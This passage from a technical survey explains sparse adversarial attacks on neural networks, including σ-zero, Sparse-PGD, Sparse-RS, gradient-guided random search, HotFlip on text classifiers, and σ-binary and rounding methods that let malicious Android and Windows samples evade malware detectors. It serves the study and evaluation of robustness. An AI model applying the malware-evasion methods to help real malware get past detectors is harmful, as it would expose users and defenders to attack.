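In the first iteration, the entry with the steepest gradient moves by 1 or as far as its range allows. An entry with a quarter of that gradient moves by at most 0.25, and the fourth step resets it to zero. Later, the threshold rises when the attack can remove changes and falls when it requires more.

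Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with 11 other attacks on 18 networks (two for MNIST, ten for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet). They used the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and 1,000 ImageNet images, ran 1,000 iterations and kept σ-zero's settings the same throughout. The strongest of the other attacks was a version of the Brendel–Bethge attack that starts from an image the network already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) was the best of the fast attacks. The table gives the median number of changed entries and the average running time per image on four of the networks.

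| Network | σ-zero | FMN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against l-infinity changes | 11 (0.7 s) | 26 (0.6 s) | 16 (4.7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l1 changes | 32 (0.4 s) | 52 (0.2 s) | 34 (5.3 s) |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 5 (1.2 s) | 12 (0.7 s) | 7 (232 s) |
| ImageNet, trained against l-infinity changes | 23 (5.7 s) | 58 (4.3 s) | 31 (178 s) |

With no limit on the number of changes, σ-zero succeeded on every image in these tests, even with only 100 iterations. The median numbers of changes make the networks look somewhat more fragile than they are, because they include images that the network already misclassifies with no changes. On one robust ImageNet network the median was 3, but that network misclassifies 37 percent of the original images.

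It is less clear how much of this success comes from the smooth count. Cinà and colleagues also removed parts of the attack, with these results on a CIFAR-10 network:

| Version | Median changed entries |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 32 |
| Threshold stays at 0.3 | 32 |
| No gradient normalisation | 65 |
| Threshold stays at 0.3, no normalisation | 505 |
| No threshold | 3,070 |

Without the threshold, the attack changes nearly every entry by a small amount. This is consistent with the zero slope in the last row of the earlier table, which means the smooth count doesn't resist an entry's first move away from zero. Normalisation probably helps because dividing the smooth count by 3,072 makes its gradient tiny, and without normalisation the attack would remove changes very slowly. Adjusting the threshold matters mainly when normalisation is missing. None of the versions leaves out the smooth count,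 but its exact shape seems unimportant. On another CIFAR-10 network, the median stayed between 12 and 14 as σ varied by a factor of a million.

### Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu return to a fixed budget, counted in pixels. They split the perturbation into two parts:

δ = p ⊙ m

The magnitude tensor p holds a proposed change for every channel of every pixel, including pixels the attack is not currently using. The mask m is 1 for the k pixels in use and 0 for the rest. The operation ⊙ multiplies each entry of p by the mask value of its pixel. This makes choosing colours and choosing positions separate problems.

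Colours are easier to update, since the only constraint on p is that the pixels stay valid. Sparse-PGD uses the standard l-infinity method and moves each value in fixed steps of a quarter of the full range, in the direction that increases the classification loss.

The mask can't move gradually between 0 and 1, so the attack keeps one real number per pixel as a continuous stand-in. The k pixels with the largest numbers form the mask. With a budget of 2 and stand-in values (2.0, 1.5, 1.4, −1.0), the attack uses the first two pixels. If the third value rises to 1.6, the third pixel replaces the second.

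Updating these numbers requires the derivative of a top-k selection, which is zero almost everywhere. Zhong and Liu leave the selection out of the derivative and treat the mask as the sigmoid of the stand-in. The sigmoid is a smooth function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The derivative for a pixel is then the gradient of the loss at that pixel, times the proposed change in p, times the slope of the sigmoid. A pixel's number rises when, according to the gradient, its proposed change would increase the loss. This also works for pixels outside the mask, because p holds a proposed change for every pixel.

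There are two ways to compute the gradient for the colours:

- The projected gradient multiplies by the actual mask, so only the k pixels in use get new colours. A pixel that enters the mask later arrives with an old or random proposal.
- The unprojected gradient multiplies by the sigmoid values instead. These are always positive and the update uses only the sign, so in effect every pixel in the image takes a full step.

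The projected version updates the perturbation only at the currently selected pixels, while the unprojected version also updates values for the other pixels, which may be selected later. Neither is better on all networks, and Zhong and Liu recommend running both. The next section covers their ensemble, sparse-AutoAttack, which combines both versions with a random search.

Small changes to the stand-in often leave the ranking, and therefore the mask, unchanged. If the mask stays the same for three consecutive iterations and the attack hasn't succeeded, Sparse-PGD replaces the stand-in with random numbers. It keeps the colours in p and continues from a new set of positions.

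Zhong and Liu added these parts to PGD₀ one at a time and measured the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained against l1 changes, with a budget of 20 pixels. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD₀ without restarts | 49.4% |
| Separate colours and mask | 58.0% |
| With the continuous stand-in | 33.9% |
| With random restarts of the mask | 18.1% |

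Splitting the perturbation weakened the attack until the stand-in provided a workable way to choose positions. The random restarts then removed almost half of the remaining robust accuracy, which suggests that following the gradient often leaves the mask stuck on a poor set of pixels.

The same design also works when the changed pixels must form a particular shape. For 3 × 3 patches, the attack keeps one number for each possible patch position (30 × 30 = 900 in a CIFAR-10 image). It selects the positions with the largest numbers and adds the pixels of each selected patch to the mask. Other templates produce rows, columns, stars or letters.

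### Small-step estimates of large changes

Each of these attacks uses derivatives to decide which positions to change, although a derivative describes only very small changes. JSMA picks the position with the best derivatives and then changes it by a large amount. SparseFool treats a curved decision boundary as flat. Sparse-PGD multiplies the gradient at a pixel by a proposed change that may span the pixel's whole range.

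Following the gradient can fail badly, as the four-input network from the first section shows. Its margin falls below zero only if the first two inputs change together, but their gradients are both zero at the original input. JSMA would give them zero saliency, and σ-zero would never move them. σ-zero would change the other two inputs and stop at a margin of 0.3. Sparse-PGD might succeed, because a random mask may include both inputs with large enough values. σ-zero succeeds on every image when it has no limit, which suggests that real networks are rarely this flat.

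A more common problem is that the gradient points to the wrong pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* examines the 0.1 percent of unused pixels that looked most promising partway through a search. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, the gradient predicted that changing one of these pixels would lower the margin by 0.46 on average, but the margin fell by only 0.07. On a robust ImageNet network, the predicted fall was 0.074, but the margin rose by 0.020. On two networks trained against Sparse-PGD, pixels with larger predicted falls tended to work less well for the attack. Sparse-PGD has no protection against such errors, because it accepts every step without checking whether the loss has improved.

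Zhong and Liu's patch experiments suggest that the attack can miss many adversarial examples as a result. Two 3 × 3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, so an attacker who can change any 20 pixels can make every change available to an attacker with two patches. Yet on a network trained against Sparse-PGD, the projected version left 84.6 percent of images correctly classified when it could choose any 20 pixels, and only 46.9 percent when it had to use two patches. Both tests seem to use the same network, since accuracy on unaltered images is 89.8 percent in each. If so, the network's true robust accuracy against 20-pixel changes is at most 46.9 percent, well below the 61.7 percent that Zhong and Liu measured with their full ensemble.

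## Attacks that search over sets of pixels

Sparse-PGD accepts every step, even one that makes the network more confident in the correct class. An attacker can avoid this by running the network on each altered image and keeping only the changes that help. This is a form of local search, in which the attacker maintains a set of k changed pixels and a colour for each. The attacker uses a proposal rule to generate a slightly different set and an acceptance rule to decide whether to switch to it.

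*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes all attacks with a pixel budget by how they propose changes and which ones they accept. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose changes and accepts all of them. At the other extreme, an attacker can propose random changes and accept only improvements. This doesn't require gradients, so black-box attackers can do it, provided they can see the network's class scores.

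### The one-pixel attack

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) uses differential evolution, a search method that combines candidate solutions to make new ones. Each candidate specifies a pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 random candidates and creates 400 more in each round, for up to 100 rounds. A new candidate replaces its predecessor only if it works better, for example by giving the target class a higher probability.

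Su and colleagues' headline success rate of 68 percent comes from a modified version of CIFAR-10 that includes blurred, clipped and noisy images. On the original images, they fooled three networks 23 to 35 percent of the time. On ImageNet, they fooled AlexNet, an early network, on 16 percent of images.

A full run of differential evolution takes about 40,000 evaluations of the network for each target class. Trying every extreme colour (each channel set to 0 or 1) at every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image would take only 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 evaluations, so a one-pixel attack hardly needs a clever search. Even so, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, found that differential evolution still dominates the 32 studies they reviewed, many of which use a narrow range of datasets.

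### Random search with Sparse-RS

Trying every combination is out of the question with 20 or 50 pixels. Sparse-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Pick k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Choose some of the changed pixels at random and restore their original colours. Replace them with the same number of unchanged pixels, again with random extreme colours.
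3. Run the network on the new image. Keep the exchange if the loss has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the network is wrong or the queries run out.

If any wrong answer counts as success, the loss is the margin. The attack always uses its whole budget and the most extreme colours, on the assumption that larger changes fool the network sooner.

Sparse-RS exchanges fewer pixels as the search proceeds. With 50 changed pixels and 10,000 queries on ImageNet, it exchanges about eight pixels at a time at first, four after 50 queries, two after 1,000 and one after 4,000. Large exchanges explore quickly, but once most of the changed pixels are useful, a large exchange usually removes some useful ones.

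Sparse-RS changed 50 pixels, or 0.1 percent of an ImageNet photograph at the usual size, and fooled two ordinarily trained networks on 97.6 and 94.6 percent of the images they had classified correctly. The median number of queries was 88 for the first network and 150 for the second. The means were 737 and 1,176, because a minority of images took thousands. Sparse-RS also did better than PGD₀, which uses gradients.

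Random search can help even an attacker with full access to a network. For example, two MNIST classifiers run an optimisation procedure for every prediction, so their gradients require too much computation. The classifiers had seemed fairly robust to an earlier black-box attack, which changed up to 12 pixels and produced error rates of 31 and 23 percent. Sparse-RS raised these rates to 55 and 51 percent on 100 test images.

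### What greedy acceptance contributes

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a simple model to show why blind proposals can work. In the model, 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, changing any one of them lowers the margin by the same amount, and the attack succeeds once its 20 changed pixels include 10 helpful ones.

Consider first an attacker who has no information about which pixels help and accepts every new set. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 of the 20 changed pixels, and the probability that a given 10 are all helpful is at most (50/1,024)¹⁰. Each set therefore succeeds with a probability of at most

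184,756 × 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

or about once in 70 million steps.

Now suppose the attacker exchanges one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements. If the set already contains j helpful pixels, an exchange is an improvement when it removes one of the 20 − j unhelpful pixels and adds one of the 50 − j helpful pixels outside the set. The expected wait for the next improvement is

20 × 1,004 / ((20 − j)(50 − j)) steps

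This comes to 20 steps for the first helpful pixel, 45 for the tenth, and about 300 for all ten. The greedy attacker keeps the helpful pixels it has already found, while the other attacker has to find all ten at once. Croce and colleagues had derived the same formula for Sparse-RS on a linear classifier with binary inputs. In this model, every changed pixel has its best colour, and random colours would slow both searches.

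### Three attacks in one ensemble

Gradients still help on many networks, so Zhong and Liu combined both approaches in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD, then the projected version, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 iterations each. Once one attack fools the network on an image, the remaining attacks are not run on that image.

The ensemble includes both versions of Sparse-PGD because the projected one is better at refining the colours of the pixels in use, while the unprojected one explores more widely. It includes Sparse-RS for networks with misleading gradients, which Zhong and Liu attribute to gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead to them. In their tests, Sparse-PGD was stronger on networks trained against l1 or l2 changes, and Sparse-RS was stronger on most of those trained against l-infinity changes.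 Sparse-RS also needs more time, and with fewer than about 1,000 iterations it was usually much weaker than Sparse-PGD.

Researchers often measure an attack's computation in forward passes, counting a backward pass as two. An iteration of Sparse-PGD then counts as three and a Sparse-RS query as one, so the ensemble can use 70,000 forward passes on a single image. Zhong and Liu needed 148 minutes to run the ensemble on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with one graphics processor. Running the three attacks separately takes about as long, because they tested one of their own robust networks and the ensemble could skip few images.

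### Gradient-guided Random Search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), a single attack meant to replace the ensemble. GRS uses the gradient to propose changes but accepts them only if the margin falls.

The reason for this caution is the error in the gradient's predictions, which the first section bounded by λC/2. To see where the bound comes from, suppose a pixel's colour changes by v, with one entry for each of its C channels. If g is the gradient at that pixel, the predicted change in the margin is g · v. This would be exact if the gradient stayed the same along the way. After a fraction t of the change, however, the gradient may have shifted by as much as λt‖v‖, where λ limits how quickly it can vary. Adding up the errors from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

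|actual change − g · v| ≤ λ‖v‖² / 2 ≤ λC / 2

The last step holds because no channel can change by more than 1. If each channel could change by at most 8/255, the bound would be about a thousand times smaller, which helps explain why gradients are more reliable for l-infinity attacks.

The predicted fall in the margin must be larger than λC/2 for the bound to guarantee that a new pixel will help. The bound guarantees the ranking of two pixels only if their predictions differ by more than the sum of their possible errors. Because λ is unknown and ReLU networks are only piecewise smooth, the design of GRS is based on measurements from trial searches on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks. The searches were paused before steps 100 and 1,000 to compare the predicted effects of changes with the actual ones.

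GRS starts with k random pixels in random colours. It then repeats these steps:

1. For each unused pixel, use the gradient to find the colour with the largest predicted fall in the margin. For each pixel in use, estimate how much it currently contributes.
2. Draw q unused pixels, loosely favouring large predicted falls, and q pixels in use, more strongly favouring small contributions. Leave out any pixel drawn since the last accepted exchange.
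3. Restore the chosen pixels in use to their original colours and give the new pixels their predicted best colours.
4. Run the network forwards and backwards. Keep the exchange if the margin has fallen, and undo it otherwise.

The number q starts at 80 percent of k and, as in Sparse-RS, shrinks during the search. The attack stops when the network misclassifies the image or after 10,000 steps, so it uses at most 30,000 forward passes per image.

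### The measurements behind the five rules

GRS never accepts a change based only on its predicted effect. Predicted and actual effects correlate weakly on robust networks, as the first section showed. The correlations were negative (−0.29 and −0.13) on two networks that Zhong and Liu trained against Sparse-PGD.

The ranking of new pixels is also unreliable, so GRS follows it loosely. For a pixel with channel values x_c and gradient entries g_c, the score is

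Σ over channels of max(−g_c(1 − x_c), g_c x_c)

A pixel with colour (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and gradient (−0.5, 0.3, 0.1) has a score of 0.4 + 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.72, and its predicted best colour is pure red, (1, 0, 0). GRS rescales the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then draws pixels with probability proportional to exp(score / T). A lower temperature T favours high-scoring pixels more strongly. At T = 4, which GRS uses, a pixel three standard deviations above the mean is about twice as likely to be drawn as an average one, compared with 20 times as likely at T = 1.

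A high temperature limits the damage when the ranking is wrong. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the pixels that would help score, on average, one standard deviation below the mean. At T = 4, GRS is then guaranteed to propose a helpful pixel at least 75 percent as often as a random draw would, but at T = 1 the guarantee falls to 22 percent. In tests on two robust ImageNet networks, the attack also did worse at T = 1, leaving 13.0 and 11.0 percent of images correctly classified, compared with 7.4 and 7.8 percent at T = 4.

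GRS uses T = 1 to choose which pixels to remove. On the four robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between a pixel's predicted contribution and the actual loss from removing it was 0.63 to 0.65. For new pixels, the corresponding correlation was only 0.06 to 0.12. Removing pixels at T = 1 weakened the attack 35 to 37 percent less than removing them at random, while removing them at T = 4 weakened it only 13 to 14 percent less. On the two networks trained against Sparse-PGD, however, removals at T = 1 weakened the attack more than random removals did.

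GRS chooses colours using only the sign of the gradient in each channel. This picked the best of the eight extreme colours in 26 to 36 percent of cases on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and 15 to 23 percent on ImageNet, compared with 12.5 percent for a random guess. Adjusting the colours further didn't make the attack stronger, so GRS uses every step for exchanges.

GRS uses a tabu list to prevent repeated proposals. The gradient stays the same until the attack accepts an exchange, so without the list, GRS could keep proposing the same few high-scoring pixels. GRS clears the list after each accepted exchange, or earlier if too few pixels remain available.

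### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 evaluation covers 13 configurations because one of the 12 networks is tested at two budgets. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on 1,000 or 2,000 test images. The budget is 20 pixels except in the first two rows. The Sparse-PGD column shows the better of the attack's two versions. All the networks are convolutional except XCiT, which is a transformer.

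| Training and network | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 5 pixels | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Ordinary, 10 pixels | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| l-infinity, PreAct ResNet-18 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| l-infinity, ResNet-18 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| l-infinity, WideResNet A | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| l-infinity, WideResNet B | 8.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| l-infinity, XCiT | 9.7 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
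| l2, PreAct ResNet-18 | 8.5 | 13.3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| l2, ResNet-18 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| l2, WideResNet C | 10.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| l2, WideResNet D | 15.4 | 18.2 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| Against Sparse-PGD, network A | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| Against Sparse-PGD, network B | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |

The nine networks trained against l-infinity or l2 changes had robust accuracies of 3.1 to 11.8 percent under GRS, compared with 48 to 69 percent under GreedyPixel, an attack that ranks the pixels only once, on the clean image.

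The two networks trained against Sparse-PGD show that testing with a single attack can greatly overstate robustness. Network B is the example from the first section, and the gap between attacks is even wider for network A, which kept about 75 percent under both versions of Sparse-PGD but only 34.8 percent under GRS. Even the GRS figures are probably too high. An earlier version of GRS, run for more than twice as many steps, lowered them to 32.1 percent for network A and 55.3 percent for network B. The patch experiment in the previous section suggests that the true figure for network B is below 47 percent, if that experiment used the same network.

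The ImageNet networks are an ordinary ResNet-50 and four networks trained against l-infinity changes. Each cell gives the robust accuracy in percent on 1,000 images, first under GRS and then under the ensemble.

| Network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 17.2 / 17.6 | 3.3 / 2.6 | 0.9 / 0.3 |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 10.5 / 11.4 | 4.0 / 4.2 | 1.3 / 1.3 |
| Robust ResNet-50 A | 20.3 / 19.1 | 7.7 / 7.6 | 3.0 / 3.7 |
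| Robust ResNet-50 B | 16.9 / 16.9 | 6.7 / 7.6 | 3.4 / 4.6 |
| Robust XCiT | 44.6 / 46.1 | 26.4 / 28.4 | 14.5 / 14.7 |

The 13 CIFAR-10 configurations and the five ImageNet networks at 50 pixels make up 18 main settings. GRS was significantly stronger than the ensemble on eight of them and significantly weaker on one, with no significant difference on the other nine. It was weaker on the l2-trained ResNet-18, where GRS alone broke 15 of the 2,000 images and the ensemble alone broke 50. Giving the earlier version of GRS about as much computation as the ensemble narrowed this gap but didn't close it. On the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, GRS also broke fewer images than the ensemble with 100 pixels, by six in 1,000, and with 50 pixels for one of three random seeds.

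GRS is a good replacement for the ensemble when time is short, since it ran 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast on CIFAR-10. Part of that speedup comes from the slow official code for Sparse-RS. Running both still gives a tighter upper bound, because across the CIFAR-10 configurations GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed.

### How much each part of GRS matters

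The next table shows how many percentage points robust accuracy rises when one part of the attack is missing. A larger rise means the part matters more. The CIFAR-10 column covers five configurations, and the ImageNet column five networks at 50 pixels. The last three rows use the earlier version of GRS, which performs about as well on CIFAR-10.

| Change to the attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
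| Accept every proposal | 11.5 to 29.2 | 9.1 to 24.0 |
| No tabu list | −0.3 to 4.0 | −0.1 to 2.0 |
| Random colours | 0.9 to 2.5 | not tested |
| Random choice of pixels | 0.5 to 1.3 | not tested |
| No use of the gradient | 1.3 to 5.9 | not tested |

Greedy acceptance clearly matters most, and the gradient adds a smaller improvement. The last row may overstate the gradient's benefit, because it compares attacks with the same number of steps, and a step without a gradient takes only a third as much computation.

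The results on network B remain partly unexplained. Its accuracy was 3.4 points lower under GRS than under Sparse-RS, although none of the measurements of single changes gives a reason to expect the gradient to help on this network.

### When the attacker sees only the label

Sparse-RS and GRS need class scores to tell whether a change has helped. Some services return only the predicted label, so every attempt looks the same until the label changes. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) describe the usual solution in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks. The attacker starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, then makes it more like the original. The survey also warns against comparing attacks that receive different feedback, since a list of scores contains far more information than a label.

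Some sparse attacks start from a misclassified input and restore changed values to their originals, accepting each restoration only if the label stays wrong. Pointwise, an older attack, chooses restorations greedily. SparseEvo evolves a population of masks that specify which changes to keep.

*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) restores values in groups. Each group contains roughly 0.1 to 0.4 percent of the values that are still changed, so groups become smaller as the attack proceeds. The attack can test the smallest changes first, the largest first, or values that it has often restored successfully. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the order and group size about every 32 queries, based on recent progress.

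The table gives the approximate median number of changed entries, converted from the shares that Zhou and colleagues report for 100 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images. They count colour channels separately, so these numbers are not comparable with the pixel budgets above.

| Images and goal | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 500 | 18 | 66 | 8 |
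| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 1,000 | 1,300 | 65 | 270 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 2,000 | 690 | 56 | 26 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | 5,000 | 240 | 350 | 60 |
| ImageNet, chosen class | 20,000 | 99,000 | 1,100 | 500 |

RLGPA needs the fewest changes in every row except the second, where SparseEvo is well ahead after 1,000 queries. The reinforcement learning may contribute little to this success. With a fixed order and group size, the median for a chosen CIFAR-10 class was 25.5 entries, not significantly different from the full attack's 24.5. Keeping the original groups throughout raised the median to 128, so regrouping seems to matter far more.

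Labels reveal more in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. The attacker can measure partial progress by counting how many labels have changed. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) uses this count to train a program that picks pixels separately within each region of the network's original output. The program earns a reward for the net increase in labels that differ from that output. An earlier reward counted every label that changed from one step to the next, so the program could also earn it by restoring labels it had already changed.

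SegPAR changed 2 to 4 percent of the pixels, using about 1,000 queries per image or fewer. Song and colleagues measured the damage by the average overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. For one convolutional network on street scenes, SegPAR reduced the overlap from 0.798 to 0.101 by changing 3.3 percent of the pixels, while SparseEvo reduced it to 0.228 by changing 5.4 percent. SegPAR had less effect on a transformer called SETR, reducing its overlap from 0.780 to 0.481.

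## Attacks on binary features, categories and graph edges

An attack on an image can adjust a colour gradually, but many other inputs, such as whether a program uses a certain function or whether two bank accounts share a transaction, have no valid intermediate values. A network can still compute a score for a feature value of 0.7, and it still has a gradient at 0 and 1, so a white-box attacker can use many of the same tools as for images. They are harder to apply because every real change is a full jump from one valid value to another.

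### Estimating the effect of a flip

Flipping a bit xᵢ turns it into 1 − xᵢ, so its value changes by

(1 − xᵢ) − xᵢ = 1 − 2xᵢ

This is +1 if the bit was 0 and −1 if it was 1. If gᵢ is the derivative of the margin with respect to that bit, a linear approximation predicts

change in the margin ≈ gᵢ(1 − 2xᵢ)

One backward pass gives this estimate for every bit. For the six-bit linear classifier in the first section, the gradient is the list of weights, and the formula gives the exact effects, which are −3 for the first bit, −2 for the second and so on. For a deep network, the error can be as large as λ/2, which is the one-channel case of the earlier bound for pixels. The attacker can't reduce this error by taking a smaller step.

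A greedy search flips the bit predicted to reduce the margin most, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, call this bit coordinate ascent. Each step of their faster variant, bit gradient ascent, flips every bit whose predicted effect is at least the root mean square of the gradient's entries. Both attacks return the best input they have visited, in case later flips lead to a worse one.

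Greedy search can choose a first flip that leads to a worse total. Suppose flip A has a predicted effect of 1.0 and flip B has 0.9, but the best flip after A adds 0.1 and the best flip after B adds 0.8. Greedy search picks A and gets a total of 1.1. Beam search keeps several partial solutions at each step, so with a beam width of 2 it would also follow B and reach 1.7.

### HotFlip

The best-known early use of this estimate is an attack on text classifiers by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*. Their network reads text one character at a time and represents each character as a row of zeros with a single 1, known as one-hot encoding. Replacing character a with character b removes the 1 at a and puts a 1 at b, so the predicted change in the loss is

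g_b − g_a

where g is the gradient of the loss at that position. The loss rises as the network becomes less confident in the correct class, so the attack picks the replacement with the largest predicted increase.

HotFlip uses beam search to combine character replacements. After each replacement, it computes a new gradient for the altered text and adds the next predicted increase in loss to the total. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam width of 10 and 20 replacements, the search takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. Testing every possible replacement at every step would take about 2.8 million forward passes.

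Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. The attacker could change up to 10 percent of the characters but could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. Beam search fooled the network on more than 90 percent of the stories, even when an attack counted as a success only if the network was at least 90 percent confident in the wrong topic. Greedy search succeeded less often. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the prediction from world news to science and technology. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.5 to 85.7 percent on the altered stories.

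Replacing whole words is harder because it can change the meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier, they required each new word to be similar to the old one and to have the same part of speech. With one or two replacements, they found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2 percent of the correctly classified reviews.

### Relaxing and rounding

Another approach is to treat the bits as continuous values, run an ordinary gradient attack and round the result. Deterministic rounding usually turns values of at least 0.5 into 1 and the rest into 0. Randomised rounding turns 0.7 into 1 with 70 percent probability.

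Rounding can undo the whole attack. Suppose ten bits are all zero and the margin is

m(x) = 4.5 − (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀)

Flipping any five of the ten bits fools this classifier. The smallest l2 change that fools it raises every bit from zero to just over 0.45. Deterministic rounding then returns all ten bits to zero, so the attack fails. Randomised rounding sets about 4.5 bits to one on average and succeeds about half the time, since it needs at least five.

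Jafari and Shameli-Sendi propose prioritised rounding, which would find those five flips. It sorts the features by how far the continuous attack moved them. Starting from the original input, it then changes one feature at a time to its new binary value, running the network after each change and stopping as soon as the network gives the wrong answer.

They compared the three rounding methods on four Android malware detectors, using σ-zero and Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack. The table gives the percentage of malicious samples that evaded detection when the number of changes was unlimited. The last three detectors are trained to resist attacks, as the next section explains.

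| Detector | σ-zero, prioritised | σ-zero, next best | l2 attack, prioritised | l2 attack, next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0 | 94.9 | 100.0 | 49.5 |
| AT-rFGSM | 86.0 | 78.6 | 68.4 | 26.1 |
| AT-MaxMA | 92.6 | 81.3 | 65.4 | 37.2 |
| PAD-SMA | 79.6 | 69.9 | 36.8 | 8.3 |

The rounding method matters most for the l2 attack, which makes many small changes and stops close to the decision boundary. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) found little difference between deterministic and randomised rounding, but it tested an attack that moves every feature by a fixed amount in each step. In the version by Al-Dujaili and colleagues, the attack takes 50 steps of 0.02, so a feature whose gradient keeps the same sign goes from 0 to 1 and needs no rounding. Such an attack may change thousands of features, so it gives a poor estimate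 of the minimum Hamming distance.

### σ-binary

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also designed an attack, σ-binary, that minimises the Hamming distance and rounds to binary values throughout the search. The attacker knows everything about the detector, including any second model that tries to recognise adversarial inputs.

The objective has three parts:

max(s₁ − s₀, −κ₁) + C · max(a − τ, −κ₂) + (1/d) · Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

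Here s₁ and s₀ are the detector's scores for "malicious" and "harmless". The second model raises an alarm when its output a exceeds τ. The last part is the smooth count from σ-zero, divided by the number of features d. A binary search sets the weight C, which balances evading the detector against evading the second model.

κ₁ and κ₂ set the search's target distance past each boundary. With κ₁ = 2, for example, the first part stays active until the "harmless" score leads by 2. With a negative κ₁, it switches off before the app evades detection, so the smooth count can remove more changes. Once the objective settles, σ-binary adjusts these values to explore both sides of the boundary, because the best binary solution may come from a continuous point that isn't the best continuous one.

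In each iteration, the attack takes a normalised gradient step and sets small changes to zero, as σ-zero does. It then applies prioritised rounding to a copy of the current solution. If the rounded copy evades both models with fewer changes than any earlier solution, the attack saves it.

The tests used 3,104 malicious samples, each with 10,000 binary features such as permissions and function calls. Four of the eight detectors add a second model to an ordinary network. KDE and DLA examine the network's internal activations, DNN+ adds an extra class for adversarial inputs, and ICNN examines the features directly. AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA use adversarial training, and PAD-SMA combines it with a second model. An app counts as malicious if either model flags it. The table gives the percentage of malicious samples that evaded detection within each budget, the median number of changes in successful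 attacks, and the percentage of harmless apps that each detector wrongly flags.

| Detector | 10 changes | 50 changes | No limit | Median changes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4 | 3.1 |
| KDE | 93.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4 | 5.5 |
| DLA | 91.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4 | 4.3 |
| DNN+ | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4 | 6.2 |
| ICNN | 94.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4 | 10.6 |
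| AT-rFGSM | 51.4 | 92.0 | 99.5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.3 | 65.2 | 96.6 | 30 | 9.6 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.3 | 89.8 | 94.6 | 13 | 10.4 |

A second model alone gave almost no protection. Adversarial training helped considerably when few changes were allowed, but the three detectors that use it raised two to three times as many false alarms as the ordinary network. AT-MaxMA was the most robust at 10 and 50 changes, while PAD-SMA was slightly ahead with no limit. The comparison with no limit is less informative, because an attacker who could set every feature freely could copy the features of an app that the detector accepts. Any success rate below 100 percent must therefore come from limits on individual features or from the attack failing to find changes that would have worked.

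PAD-SMA had previously kept its accuracy above 83 percent against 15 gradient attacks with no limit on changes. Even σ-zero with prioritised rounding evaded it 79.6 percent of the time, so much of the apparent robustness came from weak testing. Evasion also depended heavily on the attacker's knowledge, as σ-binary succeeded on 94.6 percent of samples when it took PAD-SMA's second model into account and 3.3 percent when it ignored that model.

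### Features that can only be added

Some attackers can turn a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse. Al-Dujaili and colleagues represent each Windows program as 22,761 bits, each of which records whether the program uses a certain system function. They assume that adding a feature leaves the program's behaviour unchanged but removing one might break the program, so the attacker can reach only vectors that keep every original 1. For example, the attacker can change (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) or (1, 1, 1). A vector with z zeros has 2ᶻ permitted versions, including itself.

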